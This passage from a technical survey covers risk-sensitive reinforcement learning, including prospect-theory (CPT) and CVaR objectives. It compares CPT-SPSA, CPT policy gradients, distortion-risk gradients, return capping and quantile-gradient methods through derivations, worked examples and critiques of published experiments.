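Jie and colleagues examined this question with two synthetic problems, using numerical integration and a grid search instead of CPT-SPSA. In one, the designer chooses the mean and spread of a normal distribution from a triangle with corners (0.5, 2), (0.5, 6) and (2.5, 2). Expected value is highest at (2.5, 2), but the CPT value is highest at (0.5, 6), where it is 2.65, compared with 2.37 at (2.5, 2).

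The other problem uses a skewed normal distribution with a location and a scale parameter. The expected value is highest, at 1.36, when location and scale are both 1, and the CPT value there is 1.25. The CPT value is highest, at 2.30, when location is −1 and scale is 5, but the expected value there is only 0.78.

The wider distribution has the higher CPT value in both cases, but this depends on an unusual loss factor. The paper sets it to 0.25 in these problems, so a loss counts for a quarter as much as an equal gain. Its traffic experiment uses Tversky and Kahneman's value of 2.25. With 2.25 in the first problem, the CPT value becomes negative at (0.5, 6) but stays positive at (2.5, 2), so the ranking of the two corners reverses. The examples show that the optima can differ, but not that people with typical loss aversion would choose the wider distributions.

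### Using the same algorithm for CVaR

To optimise CVaR, the designer only has to replace the CPT estimate in step 2 with the mean of the worst αm_k returns. Jie and colleagues note that their convergence argument extends to any objective whose estimation error shrinks to zero as the batch grows. CVaR's weight function has h = 1, so with g = 0.101 the batch exponent ν must exceed about 0.20.

The smoothness assumption can still fail when returns take only a few values. In the two-armed example, the 5% CVaR has a kink at θ = 1/18 and is flat above it, so at θ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 both perturbed policies have the same CVaR and the algorithm gets no direction to move in. With δ = 0.48, it compares θ = 0.98 with θ = 0.02, whose CVaR is −0.36, and the estimated gradient of −0.67 correctly points towards less gambling. A large initial perturbation can therefore help the algorithm leave a flat region,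 although it gives a poor estimate of the slope at θ.

### When to use it

To use CPT-SPSA, the designer only has to set θ and observe returns. The method therefore suits a commercial simulator whose code the designer cannot inspect, or a controller with a few thresholds. It also works when the policy's action probabilities are unavailable, or are not useful because the policy is deterministic. The designer can change the objective without deriving a new gradient.

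These advantages matter most when d is small and episodes are easy to generate. For a neural network with thousands of parameters, the noise from perturbing all of them together becomes a serious problem, and the designer usually knows the action probabilities anyway. Lepel and Barakat found that a gradient computed from those probabilities scales better to larger state spaces.

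## The policy gradient for CPT

CPT-SPSA treats the policy as a black box, but we can compute the probability of every action a neural-network policy takes. REINFORCE, the standard policy gradient algorithm for expected return, uses these probabilities. It computes the score S of each trajectory, the gradient with respect to θ of the log-probability of its actions, then multiplies S by the return and averages over trajectories. Lepel and Barakat proved that the same method works for CPT if a function φ(R) replaces the return, and they call the resulting algorithm CPT-PG.

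### Deriving the gradient

Take the gains first, and suppose that u⁺(R) can only have the values 0 = y₀ < y₁ < … < y_K. This is always so when there are finitely many states, actions and steps. Let p_k(θ) be the probability that a trajectory's gain is at least y_k. The gains part of the CPT value is then a finite sum,

C⁺(θ) = Σ (y_k − y_(k−1)) · w⁺(p_k(θ)), for k = 1, …, K.

Only the probabilities p_k depend on θ, so the chain rule gives

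∇C⁺(θ) = Σ (y_k − y_(k−1)) · w⁺′(p_k) · ∇p_k.

The next step is to express ∇p_k as an average over trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the initial state's probability, the action probabilities and the transition probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum in which only the action terms depend on θ, so the gradient of the log-probability is the score S. Since the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm,

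∇p_k = E[ S · 1{u⁺(R) ≥ y_k} ].

A trajectory with gain y_i contributes to the terms k = 1, …, i. Collecting them, its score is multiplied by the sum of (y_k − y_(k−1)) · w⁺′(p_k) up to k = i, which is the integral of w⁺′ from 0 to u⁺(R). The losses work the same way. The result is

∇C(θ) = E[ φ(R) · S ], with

φ(v) = ∫₀^{u⁺(v)} w⁺′( P(u⁺(R′) > z) ) dz − ∫₀^{u⁻(v)} w⁻′( P(u⁻(R′) > z) ) dz,

where R′ is the return of another trajectory under the same policy. The theorem assumes continuous utilities, differentiable weight functions and a policy that gives every action a positive probability. If the weight functions are the identity, their slope is 1 everywhere and φ(R) is just the utility of the return. With linear utilities as well, φ(R) = R and the formula is REINFORCE. For CVaR, φ is constant above VaR, which is why many samples go unused in the next section.

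### φ as a marginal value

Suppose we replace a small fraction t of the trajectories with ones whose return is v. The CPT value then changes at the rate φ(v) − E[φ(R)] per unit of t. So φ(v) is, up to a constant, the marginal value of one more trajectory with return v. The constant doesn't affect the gradient because the average score is zero, so an implementation can subtract the average φ from each trajectory's φ to reduce noise, as REINFORCE implementations commonly do with the average return.

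In the two-armed example at θ = 0.5, φ differs considerably from the utility.

| Return | Probability | Utility | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 7.59 | 10.24 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.45 | −2.25 | −1.40 |

The gain curve has slope 1.35 at p = 0.05, so making a win slightly more likely is worth more than its utility. The loss curve has slope 0.62 at p = 0.45, so an extra loss costs less than its utility. The score is 1/θ = 2 when the agent gambles, and the gradient is

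2 × (0.05 × 10.24 − 0.45 × 1.399) = −0.235,

the value that CPT-SPSA approximated in the previous section.

As θ falls, wins become rarer and φ(10) rises. At θ = 0.26, φ(10) is 14.59 and φ(−1) is −1.62. The gamble pays 10 one time in ten, so its average φ is 1.459 − 1.458, or about zero, and the policy gradient is also about zero. φ therefore depends on the current policy, so the algorithm has to estimate it again after every update.

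### The algorithm

One iteration of CPT-PG has four steps.

1. Run m trajectories and record the return and score of each.
2. Run n more trajectories with the same θ, compute their gains and losses, and sort the two lists.
3. Estimate φ for each of the m returns, using the sorted lists in place of the unknown tail probabilities.
4. Average φ̂(R) · S over the m trajectories and move θ in that direction.

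For step 3, write Y_(1) ≤ … ≤ Y_(n) for the sorted gains, with Y_(0) = 0. A trajectory without a gain counts as 0. If k of these gains do not exceed v⁺ = u⁺(R), the gains part of φ̂(R) is

Σ w⁺′((n − i)/n) · (Y_(i+1) − Y_(i)) + w⁺′((n − k)/n) · (v⁺ − Y_(k)), for i = 0, …, k − 1.

This approximates the integral in the definition of φ using rectangles with edges at the sampled gains. It resembles the CPT estimator from the third section, but uses the slope of the weight function and stops at the given trajectory's utility. Sorting takes time proportional to n ln n, which is negligible compared with the time taken to run the episodes.

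Lepel and Barakat write the algorithm with two separate batches, but their code uses one batch for both purposes. Their error bound still holds with one batch because it limits the error in φ for all returns at once, so the batches do not have to be independent.

### What the guarantees require

Let A be the number of steps in an episode times the largest possible score of a single action times the largest utility. Let W be the largest slope of the weight functions, and L the Lipschitz constant of that slope, meaning that the slope changes by at most L times the change in probability. Lepel and Barakat prove that the estimated gradient is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − ρ if

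m ≥ 16c²A²W² ln(4d/ρ)/ε² and n ≥ 8A²L² ln(8m/ρ)/ε²,

where c is a constant they do not specify. Both batches grow as ε^(−2), apart from logarithms, which is the ordinary rate for estimating a mean.

The number of parameters d appears only inside a logarithm, whereas the squared error of CPT-SPSA grows in proportion to d. But A may also depend on d. With a softmax policy that has a separate parameter for every state and action, the score of an action (the gradient of its log-probability) has norm at most √2, however many states and actions there are. For a neural network, this norm can grow with the size of the network.

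The algorithm needs about ε^(−2) iterations to find a point where the gradient norm is at most ε. Each iteration uses about ε^(−2) trajectories, so the total is about ε^(−4) trajectories. This result assumes a small constant step size, a twice differentiable policy with bounded derivatives, and weight functions with bounded first and second derivatives. Under these assumptions, the squared gradient norm is at most ε² on average over the iterations, so at least one iteration reaches the target.

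With shrinking step sizes, θ converges to the set of stationary points with probability 1 if θ stays bounded and both batches grow without limit. The batches can grow at any rate, unlike those in CPT-SPSA, because CPT-PG has no shrinking perturbation δ. Neither algorithm is guaranteed to find a global maximum.

### The infinite slope at 0 and 1

Tversky and Kahneman's weight functions violate these assumptions because their slopes are infinite at 0 and 1. The formula for φ̂ uses the slope at both points. If a trajectory's gain exceeds every gain in the second batch, then k = n and the last term contains w⁺′(0). With two batches of equal size and continuous returns, the best trajectory overall is in the first batch half the time. When it is, and its return is a gain, its φ̂ is infinite.

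The slope at 1 appears in the first term. If every return in the second batch is a gain, this slope multiplies a positive number, and φ̂ is infinite for every gain in the first batch. Otherwise the slope multiplies zero. Standard floating-point arithmetic evaluates infinity times zero as "not a number", which makes the whole gradient "not a number" too.

Lepel and Barakat propose to cut off both ends of the curve and stretch the rest to fit. With κ for the part removed at each end, the new weight function is

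w_κ(p) = [ w(κ + (1 − 2κ)p) − w(κ) ] / [ w(1 − κ) − w(κ) ].

It still runs from 0 to 1, and its slope is Lipschitz. The effect for the gain curve with η = 0.61 and κ = 0.01 is as follows.

| | Original | κ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at p = 0 | infinite | 3.56 |
| Slope at p = 1 | infinite | 5.61 |
| Weight of p = 0.001 | 0.0145 | 0.0035 |
| Weight of p = 0.1 | 0.186 | 0.161 |
| Weight of p = 0.5 | 0.421 | 0.427 |

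The middle of the curve hardly changes, but an event with probability 0.001 loses three quarters of its weight, which is enough to change the two-armed agent's best policy. With κ = 0.01 for both gains and losses, the CPT value at θ = 0.26 falls from 0.074 to −0.126, and the best policy is never to gamble. With κ = 0.001, the best policy is again to gamble about 27% of the time, but its value is only about 0.007, and the algorithm can get stuck at θ = 0, which is a second local maximum.

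A smaller κ also weakens the guarantee. For the gain curve, L is about 271 at κ = 0.01 and about 6,070 at κ = 0.001, so the required n is about 500 times as large. Even at κ = 0.01, with A = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound requires more than 200 million trajectories per iteration before the logarithmic factor is included. The bound covers the worst possible return distribution, and the actual error is usually far smaller. The bound is useful here mainly for proving convergence.

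An implementation that uses a single batch can avoid the infinities without changing the weight function or the designer's chosen objective. Every return is then in the sorted list, so the last term of φ̂ is always zero. The code can skip that term and never needs the slope at 0. The first term is zero unless all returns are gains, and then it is the same for every trajectory. A common constant does not affect the true gradient, so the code can skip this term too. The same applies to losses. The published guarantees do not cover this version, because the weight function's slope is still not Lipschitz.

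### Related gradients for distortion risk measures

A policy gradient for distortion risk measures came first. Vijayan and Prashanth (2021), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Distortion Risk Measures*, differentiated the distribution function F of the return and obtained

∇ρ_g(θ) = −∫ g′(1 − F(x)) ∇F(x) dx,

where g is the distortion function and the integral covers all possible returns. CPT-PG has the same true gradient in this special case, but the estimates from a finite sample differ. Vijayan and Prashanth's formula in effect measures φ downwards from the highest possible return M, while CPT-PG measures it upwards from the reference point.

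The difference affects the noise in the gradient estimate. If g is the identity, CPT-PG multiplies each score by R, while Vijayan and Prashanth's estimator multiplies it by R − M. In a 1,000-step task with rewards between −1 and 1, M is 1,000. If nearly all returns lie between −50 and 50, the estimator's multipliers are at least about 20 times as large as they need to be, and so is most of the noise. Subtracting the average multiplier removes this problem.

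Vijayan and Prashanth assume that g has bounded first and second derivatives, which again excludes Tversky and Kahneman's curve and also CVaR. Their gradient estimate has a mean squared error of order 1/m for m episodes. They also give an off-policy version, which learns from another policy's trajectories by weighting each one with the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. Both versions approach a stationary point at a rate of 1/√N after N iterations, with about √N episodes per iteration.

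A stationary point can be a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the objective still rises in some direction. *Policy Newton methods for Distortion Riskmetrics* (Pachal, Maniyar and Prashanth, 2025) uses second derivatives to escape such points. Its method estimates the gradient and the Hessian, then chooses the step that maximises a quadratic approximation of the objective minus a penalty proportional to the cube of the step's length. It finds an approximate second-order stationary point, where the gradient is of order ε at most and the objective's upward curvature in any direction is of order √ε at most.

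The August 2025 version of the paper puts the number of trajectories needed at ε^(−3.5), from about ε^(−1.5) iterations with ε^(−2) trajectories each. Lepel and Barakat cite it as ε^(−3). Either figure is better than CPT-PG's ε^(−4), and the method finds a stronger kind of stationary point. But the proof needs a bounded third derivative of the distortion function, and the Hessian of a policy with 10,000 parameters has 100 million entries. The method also has no separate utilities or weights for gains and losses. A table in the same paper lists ε^(−2) for Vijayan and Prashanth's algorithm, but at a rate of 1/√N this is the number of iterations. With √N episodes per iteration, the total would be ε^(−3) episodes, or ε^(−6) if the rate describes the squared gradient, as is usual in such proofs.

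The experiments by Pachal and colleagues do not test their gradient theorem, because the code uses a simplified estimator. It multiplies the score of the trajectory with the i-th smallest return by R_(i) · h′(1 − i/m), where h is the distortion function. The paper drops the other terms on the grounds that they average to zero, which is wrong because the rank of one trajectory depends on the returns of the others.

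This can drive training to the wrong policy. For example, the Gini deviation, one of the paper's objectives, measures how spread out the returns are and has h(p) = p − p². If the return is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the Gini deviation is p − p², which is highest at p = 0.5. Its slope with respect to p is 1 − 2p, but in large batches the simplified estimator gives 1 − p. This is positive for every p below 1, so training drives p to 1, where the deviation is zero.

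The published results are consistent with this error. On Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, training for Gini deviation gave a mean return of 124.8, compared with 103.0 for training on expected return. On a grid with a cliff, the Newton method with Gini deviation averaged −13.6 with a worst episode of −123, while the risk-neutral Newton method averaged −16.0 with a worst episode of −24. We would expect a higher mean from an estimator that favours high returns, but not from an objective that measures only spread.

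### CPT-PG against CPT-SPSA

The two-armed example allows a direct comparison of noise. Each method below uses 2,000 episodes to estimate the gradient at θ = 0.5 once.

| Method | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|
| CPT-SPSA, δ = 0.1, independent batches | 0.55 |
| CPT-SPSA, δ = 0.1, common random numbers | 0.24 |
| CPT-PG, two batches of 1,000 | 0.17 |
| CPT-PG, one batch of 2,000 | 0.06 |

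CPT-SPSA with independent batches would need more than 80 times as many episodes to match the last row. CPT-PG is less noisy because it does not divide by a small perturbation. It does better with one batch than with two, partly because the single batch is larger and partly because using the same batch throughout makes two errors partly cancel. When the sample happens to contain too many wins, more trajectories get the high multiplier φ(10), but the multiplier itself is lower because the weight curve is flatter there.

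This example has only one parameter, so it leaves out the noise that CPT-SPSA adds by perturbing many parameters at once. Lepel and Barakat compared the algorithms on square grids with sides of 3, 5 and 9. The agent starts in the top right corner and can move in four directions. On a grid of side n, the penalty is 1/n for each move and 2/n for an attempt to leave the grid. The episode ends with a positive reward when the agent reaches a diagonal line of cells. All cells on the line have the same expected reward, but the reward is fixed in the centre cell and random in the others.

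Both algorithms started from random movement and trained a policy with separate action probabilities for each cell, using a step size tuned for each algorithm. Over ten runs per grid, CPT-SPSA did worse as the grid grew, but CPT-PG did not. The results appear only as learning curves, so the size of the gap is hard to judge. Theory predicts that CPT-SPSA will do worse on larger grids, because a perturbation estimate is typically about √d times as long as the true gradient, where d is the number of entries in the policy table. The tables for these grids have up to 36, 100 and 324 entries, so this factor rises from about 6 to 18.

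The larger grids also have longer paths, so the experiment does not separate the effect of more parameters from that of longer episodes. The results support the claim that CPT-PG scales better than CPT-SPSA. However, 324 parameters are few for a neural network, and the experiment does not show how well CPT-PG works with many thousands.

### Tests on small tasks

A problem with two actions is a good check on the code because the designer can compute the best policy by hand. Lepel and Barakat trained agents on two such problems. In the first, the agent chooses between a sure gain of 2 and an even chance of 5 or 0. The second problem replaces the gains with losses of the same size. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes in batches of 10, with five runs.

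| Objective | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | gamble | safe |
| Exponential utility | safe | safe |
| CPT | safe | gamble |

The CPT agent is cautious with gains and takes risks with losses, as prospect theory describes. Expected utility can produce both choices if the utility function is concave for gains and convex for losses, although the paper concludes that it cannot. With the paper's exponent of 0.6 and loss factor of 2.5, the sure gain is worth 1.52 and the gamble 1.31, while the sure loss is worth −3.79 and the gamble −3.28. The weight function listed in the paper's appendix, if read as pairs of slope and intercept, is w(p) = p, which leaves probabilities unchanged.

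The result also depends on the exponent. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, the agent should choose the sure option in both problems. The sure gain is worth 1.84 and the gamble 1.73, while the sure loss is worth −4.14 and the gamble −4.21.

Another small test does involve probability weighting. It reuses the problem from the second section in which the best policy takes the sure reward 80% of the time and gambles otherwise. Lepel and Barakat trained the agent 100 times at each of several batch sizes. The learned probability of taking the sure reward approached 80% as the batches grew, with an error roughly proportional to one over the square root of the batch size. The test shows that CPT-PG can learn a randomised policy, although with small batches the agent gambled too often.

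In a more practical task, an agent with solar panels and a battery decides how much electricity to buy or sell over 24 hours, at prices from a national network. Lepel and Barakat trained the agent with three weight functions and ran the resulting policies 10,000 times. The risk-averse policy had the mildest bad outcomes, the risk-seeking policy had the best good outcomes, and the risk-neutral policy had the highest mean. Comparing the distributions of returns in this way shows whether the weight function changed the agent's behaviour as intended.

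The trading experiment does not allow that comparison. The agent takes a long, short or neutral position in Bitcoin, using prices from May 2018 to March 2022. Its reward is the change in the log of the portfolio's value, after fees and interest. The listed settings are 100 episodes of 25 steps in batches of 5, and the paper shows median curves over ten runs for several utility functions. It reports that lowering either the reference point or the utility exponent leads to higher CPT returns.

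Both effects would appear even if the agent's trading did not change. Lowering the reference point makes every gain larger and every loss smaller, so it raises the CPT value of any fixed policy. A lower exponent raises the utility of gains smaller than 1. For example, a gain of 0.1 has a utility of 0.13 with an exponent of 0.88 and 0.32 with an exponent of 0.5. Testing whether the utility function changed the trading would require comparing the policies' profits and losses in money, preferably on prices from outside the training period.

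Batches of five are also too small for many weight functions. When one batch is used for both purposes, as in the paper's code, φ̂ depends only on the slopes at p = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. With the weight function from the paper's counterexamples, which is steep only up to p = 0.1, all five slopes are 5/9, so φ̂ is 5/9 of the utility for every gain. The algorithm then maximises expected utility on these gains, and the emphasis on the best 10% of outcomes has no effect.

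## The policy gradient for CVaR and its unused samples

CVaR does not depend on differences among returns above its threshold q, and neither does its policy gradient. At a tail level of 5%, only about 50 trajectories in a batch of 1,000 contribute to the gradient estimate. The estimate is therefore noisy, and it is exactly zero when the worst returns are all equal. Much recent work on training for CVaR is on ways to learn from the other 950 trajectories.

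### Deriving the gradient

The CPT gradient multiplies each trajectory's score S by φ(R), which integrates the slope of the weight function up to the trajectory's return. For CVaR, this slope is 1/α at every level below q and 0 above it, so φ rises with the return as far as q and then stays constant:

φ(R) = min(R, q)/α + a constant.

The constant does not affect the true gradient, and choosing the one that makes φ zero at q leaves only the tail:

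∇CVaR_α(θ) = (1/α) E[ min(R − q, 0) · S ] = E[ (R − q) · S | R ≤ q ].

The second equality holds when exactly a fraction α of returns lies at or below q.

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor had already derived this formula directly in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*. Let f be the density of the return. CVaR is then 1/α times the integral of z·f(z) up to q. A change in θ alters f and also moves q, so the derivative has two terms:

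∇CVaR_α = (1/α) [ ∫ z ∇f(z) dz + q f(q) ∇q ].

The tail's probability must stay at α, so ∫ ∇f(z) dz + f(q) ∇q = 0. Using this to eliminate ∇q gives (1/α) ∫ (z − q) ∇f(z) dz. Since ∇f equals f times ∇log f, this is the average of (z − q) ∇log f over the tail. A further proof shows that the score of the whole trajectory can replace ∇log f, which is rarely available.

To estimate the gradient, the designer runs N trajectories, takes the ⌈αN⌉-th smallest return as q̂, and computes

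(1/(αN)) Σ (R_i − q̂) · S_i over the trajectories with R_i ≤ q̂.

It is tempting to run ordinary REINFORCE on the worst trajectories, without subtracting q̂. This fails because the average score is zero over all trajectories but not over the tail. Suppose the return is normal with mean θ and standard deviation 1, and α = 0.5. Raising θ by 1 raises CVaR by 1, so the true gradient is 1. Without q, the average estimate is 1 − 0.80θ, which has the wrong sign once θ exceeds 1.25. (The paper's appendix uses the same example but reverses the sign of θ.)

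### Conditions, bias and convergence

The convergence theorem of Lepel and Barakat does not cover CVaR, because the slope of CVaR's weight function jumps at p = α. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* places the smoothness conditions on the return instead. The return must be bounded and continuous, with a positive density at q. The score must be bounded, and the gradients of VaR and CVaR must exist and be bounded. The jump in the slope then matters little, because the return equals q with probability zero.

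The estimate is biased because q̂ comes from the same sample. The paper proves that the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. It shrinks faster in the normal example, where the average estimate is exactly 1 − 1/(αN) times the true gradient whenever αN is a whole number. With α = 0.05 and N = 1,000, the average estimate is 2% too small.

Gradient ascent with this estimate converges with probability 1 to the stable stationary points of the projected problem if CVaR is continuously differentiable in θ, the step sizes satisfy the usual conditions, and the sum over iterations of the step size times the estimate's bias is finite. Batches therefore have to grow, but they can grow very slowly. With step sizes of 1/i, a batch of (ln i)⁴ trajectories at iteration i is enough, which is about 2,300 at iteration 1,000 and 36,000 at iteration one million.

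The paper tested the method on Tetris with α = 0.05 and 1,000 games per update. Clearing one, two, three or four lines at once scored 1, 4, 8 or 16 points, so the agent could take small, reliable scores or build up for a large one. Training on CVaR gave a higher CVaR and a lower mean than an ordinary policy gradient. The CVaR policy avoided deep wells in the stack, which can lead to high scores but bring the game closer to its end. Both methods started from a policy with some ordinary training, so the experiment did not test CVaR training from scratch.

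A designer may prefer to maximise the mean while keeping CVaR above some limit. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and co-authors developed algorithms for this constrained problem using the Rockafellar-Uryasev form of CVaR. The algorithms adjust three quantities at different speeds: the threshold b fastest, the policy more slowly, and the penalty for violating the constraint slowest. The slower quantities stay almost constant while a faster one adjusts, which makes a convergence proof possible. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* criticises an earlier three-speed method by Borkar and Jain because the slowest rate determines the overall speed. The paper recommends using its own gradient estimate in an ordinary penalty method, which needs only one learning rate.

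### How noisy the estimate is

At α = 0.05 and N = 1,000, the tail contains 50 trajectories. The best of them has weight zero because its return is q̂, which leaves 49. In the normal example, one trajectory's contribution to the gradient has a variance of about 45 for the 5% CVaR and 2 for the mean, with the mean return as the baseline for the latter. CVaR therefore needs about 23 times as many trajectories for the same precision, close to the factor of 20 expected from discarding 95% of the data.

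Subtracting a different constant from φ gives the other 95% of trajectories a non-zero weight, but even the best constant lowers the variance only from 45 to 39. All returns above q still have the same φ, so these trajectories give no information about which of their actions were better. To solve this, a method needs to change the objective during training, use information from individual steps, or collect different trajectories.

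With importance sampling, the designer alters the simulator's transition probabilities so that bad episodes occur more often, then weights each trajectory by the ratio of its original probability to its new one. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* reports that this more than doubled the speed of convergence in Tetris with α = 0.01 and batches of 200 games, where only two games per batch fall in the tail. The method requires a simulator with adjustable probabilities and some knowledge of what makes episodes go badly.

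### When the gradient vanishes

In the two-armed example, the 5% CVaR is flat above θ = 1/18 and has a gradient of −18 below it. An agent that starts at θ = 0.5 therefore never moves towards the optimum at θ = 0. Its return is −1 in about 450 of 1,000 episodes, so the worst 50 returns and q̂ are all −1, and R − q̂ is zero for every episode in the tail.

*Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* notes that discrete rewards violate its assumptions, but describes the issue as unimportant in practice and suggests adding a little smooth noise to the return. In the two-armed example, normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives a gradient of about −0.01 at θ = 0.5. This gradient has the right direction but is nearly 2,000 times smaller in magnitude than at low θ. Plain gradient ascent would hardly move θ, but an optimiser such as Adam could follow the gradient because it rescales its steps by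 the size of recent gradients.

A nonzero gradient can point away from the best policy. Suppose action A always returns −1, while action B returns −5 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise. Always choosing B gives a 5% CVaR of −0.1, which is much better than the −1 from always choosing A. But if the agent picks each action half the time, the worst 5% of its returns consists of B's rare failures and many of A's losses of −1. Its CVaR is then −1.04, and the quickest way to improve it is to choose A more often, which removes the failures. The exact gradient therefore leads to the worse policy, because almost all of B's returns are 0, which is above the threshold, and returns above the threshold don't affect the gradient.

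Greenberg and colleagues (2022) called this kind of problem "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. It does the most harm early in training, when many high returns come from better actions rather than luck.

### Annealing, resampling and mixing

Greenberg and colleagues proposed starting with the ordinary mean, which is CVaR at α = 1, and gradually lowering α to its target. This assumes that training can get from the best risk-neutral policy to the best cautious one without getting stuck, which can fail in the two-armed example. At θ = 0.5, the CVaR gradient reduces gambling when α is between 0.45 and 0.95. But at α = 1 the agent learns to gamble more, which raises θ and narrows this range. If θ reaches 1 before α starts to fall, the range is empty, because the gradient increases gambling for α above 0.9 and is zero below that. The schedule therefore has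 to start lowering α early and do so slowly.

Their second proposal was to sample difficult conditions more often, using the cross-entropy method to find them. The designer must be able to describe and control at least part of the environment's randomness as a context, such as the weather or the position of an obstacle. Like other importance sampling, the method reduces noise but leaves the true gradient unchanged, so it cannot help where that gradient is zero.

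*A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo et al., 2024) combines a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one. Every trajectory can help train the risk-neutral part, so the algorithm wastes less data. The method works best when the cautious and risk-neutral policies agree in most states, for example when a robot must walk the same way whichever route it takes. The two-armed example doesn't meet this condition, because the policies disagree about its only decision.

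### Return capping

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps all the trajectories but replaces any return above a cap C with C. The agent then maximises E[min(R, C)], which is an ordinary expected-reward problem. It proves that if C is the VaR of the CVaR-optimal policy, any policy that maximises this objective also maximises CVaR.

The result also follows from the Rockafellar-Uryasev form, as Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, point out. Since max(b − R, 0) = b − min(R, b),

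b − (1/α) E[ max(b − R, 0) ] = b − b/α + (1/α) E[ min(R, b) ].

For a fixed b, only the last term depends on the policy, so optimising the policy with returns capped at b is the policy part of a joint maximisation over b and θ.

If the cap equals the current policy's VaR, the capped return is α times φ, up to a constant, so its gradient is α times the CVaR gradient. The methods differ when the cap is higher. In the two-armed example, the best policy has a VaR of 0. With C = 0, the capped return averages −0.9θ, so the gradient is −0.9 at every θ and training reaches the optimum from any starting point. Any cap strictly between −1 and 9 leads to the same policy. A cap of 0 also solves the problem with actions A and B, where the capped return averages −1 for A and −0.005 for B.

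In practice, the designer does not know the best policy's VaR, so Mead and colleagues move the cap towards the current policy's VaR after each update, but never below a minimum Cᴹ. Without this minimum, alternating between the best b for the policy and the best policy for b would stop at once at θ = 0.5, far from the joint maximum, because the current VaR there is −1 and a cap of −1 makes all returns equal.

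The CVaR of any known policy is a safe minimum, because it cannot exceed the VaR of the best policy. Mead and colleagues suggest a value slightly above the CVaR of an agent that does nothing, but this is not guaranteed to be safe. In the two-armed example, the do-nothing policy has a CVaR of 0 and is already optimal, so the designer would have to know the optimal policy to set the minimum this way.

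The method also divides the capped return among individual steps. If Z_t is the reward accumulated before step t, the adjusted reward is min(Z_{t+1}, C) − min(Z_t, C). A value function can then estimate how much each action contributed. Luo and Delage note that the adjusted rewards add up correctly only without discounting. Mead and colleagues list a discount factor of 0.99 for all their tasks. At that rate, the last reward in a 161-step maze episode shrinks to a fifth of its value.

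### Tests of return capping

Mead and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a policy gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. They compared return capping with the standard CVaR gradient and with their own CVaR-PPO, which runs PPO on only the worst fraction α of trajectories. They report CVaR mainly in learning curves, so the outcomes of individual runs are the clearest results. The table gives the number of environment steps used to train with return capping.

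| Task | α | Steps | Return capping | CVaR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting game | 0.2 | 1,000,000 | Highest CVaR | Lower CVaR |
| Driving through a road network | 0.05 | 400,000 | Converged | Similar, but 2 of 8 runs did not learn to reach the goal |
| Continuous maze | 0.05 | 1,000,000 | Best route in 6 of 6 runs | Best route in 2 of 6 runs |
| Discrete maze | 0.2 | 100,000 | Best route | Best route, in about twice as many steps |
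| Lunar Lander | 0.2 | 1,500,000 | Landed safely on the low-risk side | Chose the low-risk side but was too cautious |

In the betting game, the agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. The agent trained with the standard CVaR gradient learned to bet nothing. In the mazes, a short route passes a guard who may impose a large penalty, and a longer route avoids the guard. In the continuous maze, none of the standard method's six runs reached the goal. The method also failed to find a successful policy in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing.

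These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the cap. The standard gradient had no value function, and CVaR-PPO does not follow the CVaR gradient. CVaR-PPO trains its value function only on the tail, so it subtracts roughly the tail's mean instead of q. In the normal example at α = 0.05, this reduces the average update to 0.14 times the true gradient. A fairer baseline would have used the correct gradient with a value function.

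The best minimum cap also varied between tasks. Setting it to the best policy's VaR, as the theorem suggests, gave the best results in the betting game and the road network but the worst in both mazes, where agents settled on the short route. A low cap made the maze agents indifferent to route length at first, so they explored more. In Lunar Lander, the do-nothing minimum was unreliable, so Mead and colleagues used the CVaR of a trained risk-neutral policy instead. Training that policy takes another 400,000 steps.

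### Quantile gradients

Luo and Delage use a different route to the discarded data. CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to α, so they maximise

(1 − ω) CVaR_α(R) + ω · (average of VaR_β(R) for β between 0 and α).

The two terms are equal, so the weight ω changes only how the algorithm estimates the gradient. Unlike CVaR, VaR has a kind of Bellman equation if the agent tracks a changing level β. The algorithm can therefore learn the second term from every step of every trajectory.

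The algorithm trains a network v(s, β) to predict the β-quantile of the future return from state s. Each trajectory starts with a random β between 0 and α. Suppose the prediction is 5 and the agent receives a reward of 2. Without discounting, it still needs 3, so the new β is the lowest level at which the network predicts at least 3 from the next state. The algorithm then rates the action by

β − P( r + v(s′, U) < v(s, β) ),

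where U is a random level between 0 and 1, so that v(s′, U) is a random draw from the predicted future return. An action gets a high rating if it makes the agent less likely to fall short of its current target.

This does not remove flat regions from the objective. At θ = 0.5 in the two-armed example, every quantile up to 45% is −1, so with exact predictions all outcomes get the same rating. Prediction errors may help, because they can push the agent towards the safe arm but not away from it. If the network predicts −0.99 instead of −1, a lost gamble falls below the prediction and gets a rating of β − 1, while the safe arm gets β. If it predicts slightly less than −1, all ratings are again equal.

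Luo and Delage restrict the method to policies that observe only the state. They prove that the best such policy for VaR maximises the expected rating when v is that policy's own quantile function. It is an open question whether training from an arbitrary start will find this policy. In two of their three tasks, they reduce ω to 0 during training, so that the final phase is ordinary CVaR gradient ascent with its usual guarantee. In the third task, a maze, they keep ω at 0.5.

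They compared the method with five others, including the standard CVaR gradient, return capping and mixture policies. Each update used 20 trajectories, and each curve averages ten runs. They set α to 0.1 for the maze and 0.2 for the other two tasks.

- In the maze, the standard gradient failed. Return capping reached high returns but did not choose the cautious route in every run. The quantile method quickly settled on the cautious route.
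- In Lunar Lander, return capping and the quantile method both reached high returns quickly, but only the quantile method landed on the low-risk side almost every time.
- In a pole-balancing task, return capping often stayed in a region with noisy rewards. The standard gradient avoided the region but learned slowly, while the quantile method combined caution with high returns.

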